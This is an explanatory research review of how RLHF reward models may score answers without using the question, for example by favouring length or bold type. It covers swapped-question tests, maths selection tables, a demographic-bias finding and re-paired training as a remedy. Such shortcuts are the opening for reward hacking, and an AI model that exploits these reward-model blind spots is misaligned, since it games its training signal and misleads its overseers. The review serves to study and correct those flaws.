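A reward model compares two answers to the same question by the difference between their scores. If each score were the sum of a part for the question and a part for the answer, the question's part would cancel out, and the choice would depend only on the answers. For example, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) note in *RRM* that if 80% of the preferred answers are longer than the rejected ones, a model can be right 80% of the time by counting tokens.

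Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, tested whether QRM-Llama3-8B, a model that scores answers, ignores the question. They took pairs of answers from two of its training datasets and replaced the question with others from the same data. On average, the difference between the two answers' scores stayed close to its original value. A model that ignored the question would behave this way, but the behavior isn't clearly a mistake. Neither answer fits a random question, so no particular difference is correct, and a clearly written answer may still deserve a higher score than a confused one.

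Mathematics gives a cleaner test because each answer is right or wrong. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, had a language model produce several solutions to each problem and let a reward model pick one. They then removed the problem from the reward model's input, or replaced it with a different one. The table shows the percentage of correct picks, averaged over four sets of problems:

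| Problem shown to the reward model | Llama-based, final score only | Llama-based, step by step | Skywork 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right one | 35.2 | 33.0 | 67.4 |
| None | 32.2 | 31.1 | 67.2 |
| A wrong one | 24.0 | 23.2 | 64.7 |
| No reward model, one solution | 24.8 | 24.8 | 64.4 |

The Llama-based models chose from 8 solutions and the Skywork model from 16. Xu and colleagues emphasise that removing the problem matters little. The first Llama-based model kept about 70% of its benefit without seeing the problem, probably because a written solution reveals much of the problem. With the wrong problem, though, both Llama-based models lost the whole benefit, which would not have happened if they had ignored the problem.

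Removing an input shows whether the model can do without it, and replacing it with a wrong one shows whether the model uses it, so the two changes lead to different conclusions. The same applies to sentence pairs. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) cites a finding by Srikanth and Rudinger that inference models can do well without the premise but still use it when they have it.

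The broadest evidence comes from *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026), which scored each answer under its own question and under four random wrong ones. In six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the right question gave the highest score for 88% to 99% of the answers, compared with 20% by chance. Wrong questions on related tasks also lowered the scores, but usually by less than random ones. The match between answer and question accounted for the largest part of the variation in scores, 4 to 18 times as much as the answer by itself. Three of the six models were trained on pairs of answers, so this kind of training allows a model to ignore the question but doesn't force it to.

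These results don't contradict those of Mao and colleagues. A wrong question may lower the scores of both answers by a similar amount, because both are now off topic, and leave the difference between them roughly unchanged. A reward model could therefore detect that an answer belongs to a question and still rank two relevant answers mainly by qualities unrelated to the question. Such a model would resemble a relatedness detector, which rejects (rifle, animal) but can't distinguish (dog, animal) from (dog, cat).

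Models with similar accuracy can differ in how much their scores depend on the question. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models in several ways, and some of them ranked about 75% of held-out answer pairs correctly. With the wrong question, one of these models' scores fell by 1.95 standard deviations and another's by 2.76.

A model that takes the question into account can also be swayed by irrelevant details in it. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) tested one of the same six reward models on identical answers, changing only a demographic attribute in the prompt. The model gave systematically higher scores when the prompt specified white or male.

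To counter shortcut learning, Liu and colleagues add re-paired examples to the training data, as others had done with words. In these examples, an answer written for the question is labeled better than one taken from a different question, and two answers taken from different questions are labeled a tie. An answer with a lot of bold type then wins when paired with its own question but not with others, which weakens the link between bold type and winning. The change raised the reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test, from 80.61% to 84.15%. A language model trained with the new reward model also won 52.5% of comparisons on a test that corrects for answer length, up from 33.5%.

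The gains are substantial, but the added examples don't fully eliminate the shortcut. A reward model can fit all of them by checking whether each answer is on topic, and still score the longer answer higher when both are on topic. Preventing this would require training on pairs of questions about the same topic, where the better answer to one is the worse answer to the other.
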